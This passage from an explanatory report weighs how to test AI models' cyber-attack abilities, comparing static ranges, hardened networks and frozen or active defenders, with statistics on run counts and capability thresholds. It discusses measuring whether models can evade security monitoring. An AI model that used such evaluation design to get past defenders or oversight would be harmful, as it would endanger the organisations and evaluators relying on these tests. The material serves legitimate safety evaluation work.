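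Isolation also makes a range less realistic. Most organisations use cloud services for logins and security, as AISI notes in its report on Zero Energy, but the range had no cloud services or internet connection. Real systems like those Irregular uses avoid some of this problem, but the evaluator has to control access to real devices and software and report any new flaws to their makers.

### What the main groups recommend

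Five groups have taken positions on what should replace saturated tests, and they are partly trying to solve different problems.

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND recommend including active defenders, even though this adds cost and makes results depend on the defenders' skill. Their main reason is realism, because models can now do more than simpler tests can measure. They add that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders.

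Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues favour AI defenders mainly because they expect them to preserve headroom as models improve. They add that a defender's behaviour varies from run to run, so no fixed attack plan can guarantee success. But this variation also makes scores less precise.

One argument for opponents can fail while the other holds. If attackers learn to beat every frozen defender, the environment no longer provides headroom, but RAND's reason for using an opponent still applies. A 100% success rate against a realistic defender would be valuable evidence about danger, although it couldn't rank the attackers. An evaluator who wants an opponent only for headroom should first check whether harder tasks would provide it with fewer resources.

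Irregular prefers many real systems in which nobody has planted a flaw. It argues that tests built on published flaws partly measure recall, while searches for flaws in the wild can't be repeated or compared between models. FrontierCyber is meant to avoid both problems. Irregular also thinks single-skill tests are insufficient because a real attack combines many steps, so it built longer scenarios. Its targets keep their automatic defences and it may add detection pressure later, so it is not opposed to defenders. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use Irregular's evaluations, which gives the company a commercial interest in this approach.

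Besides larger sets and harder examples, Akhtar and colleagues recommend scoring different skills separately, replacing tasks regularly, rotating hidden subsets and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. These measures cost little compared with building a defended network. But the team studied text benchmarks for language models and did not compare them with tests that contain a reacting opponent, and part of its evidence for larger sets comes from its own formula. Its advice is more useful for ranking models than for judging whether an attacker could get past a security team.

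AISI has so far chosen harder ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists limited realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons for moving away from capture-the-flag tasks. The institute's ranges were meant to include defensive tools, but in Zero Energy nobody responded to the alerts. AISI has announced better isolation and a second starting position for the next version, but not a reacting defender, so that version may still not show whether a model could evade a security team.

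### Three cases

A research group that has 40 capture-the-flag tasks and uses the scores only to rank models should write more and harder tasks if the best models all score above 90%. An opponent would add cost and a second source of variation, and the group would still only want to rank the models. About 60 tasks with difficulties between the abilities of the leading models should be enough to separate two models one Rasch unit apart, or about 30 if the group compares their results task by task.

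The group should try the candidate tasks on several models and keep those that some models solve some of the time, without selecting against any one model. It should also keep a few moderately difficult old tasks to link the old and new sets. It should include some evasion tasks and score them separately, because GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor in Irregular's evasion tests. A small test with a frozen defender becomes worthwhile if models rank differently on the evasion tasks than on the others and the group's readers care about attacks on monitored networks.

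In the second case, a new model completes an institute's static range in all ten runs, and the institute has to advise whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The full score is already useful for this decision. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's strong test results that the model could exploit systems with weak security. If the institute's threshold covers weakly protected and unmonitored networks, the new model has reached it, and the institute doesn't need to add a defender to confirm this.

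If the threshold refers to organisations with a working security team, the institute should add a reacting opponent, because more passive ranges can't show whether the model has crossed that threshold. It should keep the stronger safeguards in place during the new tests. If the model then fails all 20 of 20 defended runs, its true success rate could still be almost 14% (the upper 95% bound). Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to that network and that defender.

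Even a 5% success rate may be too high. An attacker who tried 20 similar organisations with a 5% chance at each would get into at least one 64% of the time. The institute should judge the danger by both the success rate of a single attack and the number of attacks someone could carry out.

An assessment should also consider who will have the model's abilities later. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects models comparable to Astra to be openly available during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones. A developer's safeguards can't restrict a similar model that anyone can download, so an assessment that relies on those safeguards may be out of date within months.

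The third case is a laboratory that wants to report progress in cyber skills every quarter. It should use a broad set of tasks with graded difficulty and renew part of it regularly. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow by a factor of about 1.6 each quarter and about 34 over two years. A laboratory whose best model now completes ten-hour tasks would need tasks of about 340 hours by then. Writing all the longer tasks at the start would be impractical, so the laboratory should add them as models improve.

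Each time the laboratory changes the task set, it should run several older models on both versions to link their scores. If each link has an error of 0.1 units of ability, roughly the error when linking through five models, the total error after eight independent quarterly links would be about 0.1 × √8, or 0.28 units. Running one old model on every version reduces this accumulated error because it links distant quarters directly, as long as the tasks don't become too hard for that model.

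The laboratory should not use a defender that improves every quarter, because attackers' scores might stay flat even as the attackers got much better. It could add a small series of runs against one frozen defender to see whether progress on tasks carries over to defended networks. Those runs would support the main trend but could not replace it, since a few dozen long runs can detect only large changes.

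### Running the same networks under three conditions

An owner who is still unsure can combine the options by having the tested systems attack the same networks under three conditions: with no defender, after fixed hardening, and with a frozen opponent active on the hardened network. Comparing the results separates the effect of hardening from the effect of the opponent's reactions. The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could not separate these effects.

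To make the three conditions comparable, the tester saves several hardened copies of each network, keeps the defender's management software in every condition and checks that ordinary services keep working. Before the test, a skilled person or an agent with detailed instructions should complete every hardened network at least once, because a score of zero could otherwise mean that there was no way in.

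A pilot could test two systems, a current model and its predecessor, on eight small networks. Three runs per system on each network in each of three conditions would make 144 runs. If each run cost as much and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the attackers' computing would cost about $24,000 and their runs would total 2,200 hours. With 20 copies running in parallel, the pilot would take less than five days. The same two systems should also attempt about 30 new, harder tasks. This would cost little and show whether difficulty alone restores the gap between the systems.

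The next table gives invented scores for four possible outcomes, with the older system first in each pair.

| No defender | Hardened | Hardened, with opponent | What to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 99% | 45%, 80% | 40%, 75% | Hardened networks without an opponent |
| 97%, 99% | 92%, 96% | 40%, 75% | Networks with a frozen opponent |
| 97%, 99% | 92%, 96% | 88%, 94% | Harder networks or a stronger opponent |
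| 97%, 99% | 3%, 5% | 0%, 0% | Milder hardening, then another pilot |

In the first outcome, the opponent lowers both scores a little but separates the systems no better than hardening does, so an owner who only needs to rank them can leave the opponent out. If the 30 harder tasks separate the systems equally well, the owner can leave out the networks too. An owner who has to judge danger should look at the scores themselves as well as the gap between them. In the second outcome, the newer system still succeeds in three quarters of the defended runs, which is alarming regardless of how well the test ranks the two systems.

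With 24 runs per system in each condition, a gap of less than about 27 points between the two systems could be due to chance. To show that the opponent separates the systems better than hardening does, the gap with the opponent would have to be about 37 points larger than the gap with hardening. The pilot can therefore identify only large effects, and if two options give similar results, the owner should choose the simpler one. A second frozen defender with a different strategy is also worth adding before the full test. If it reverses the order of the two systems, the owner will need a pool of defenders rather than a single one.
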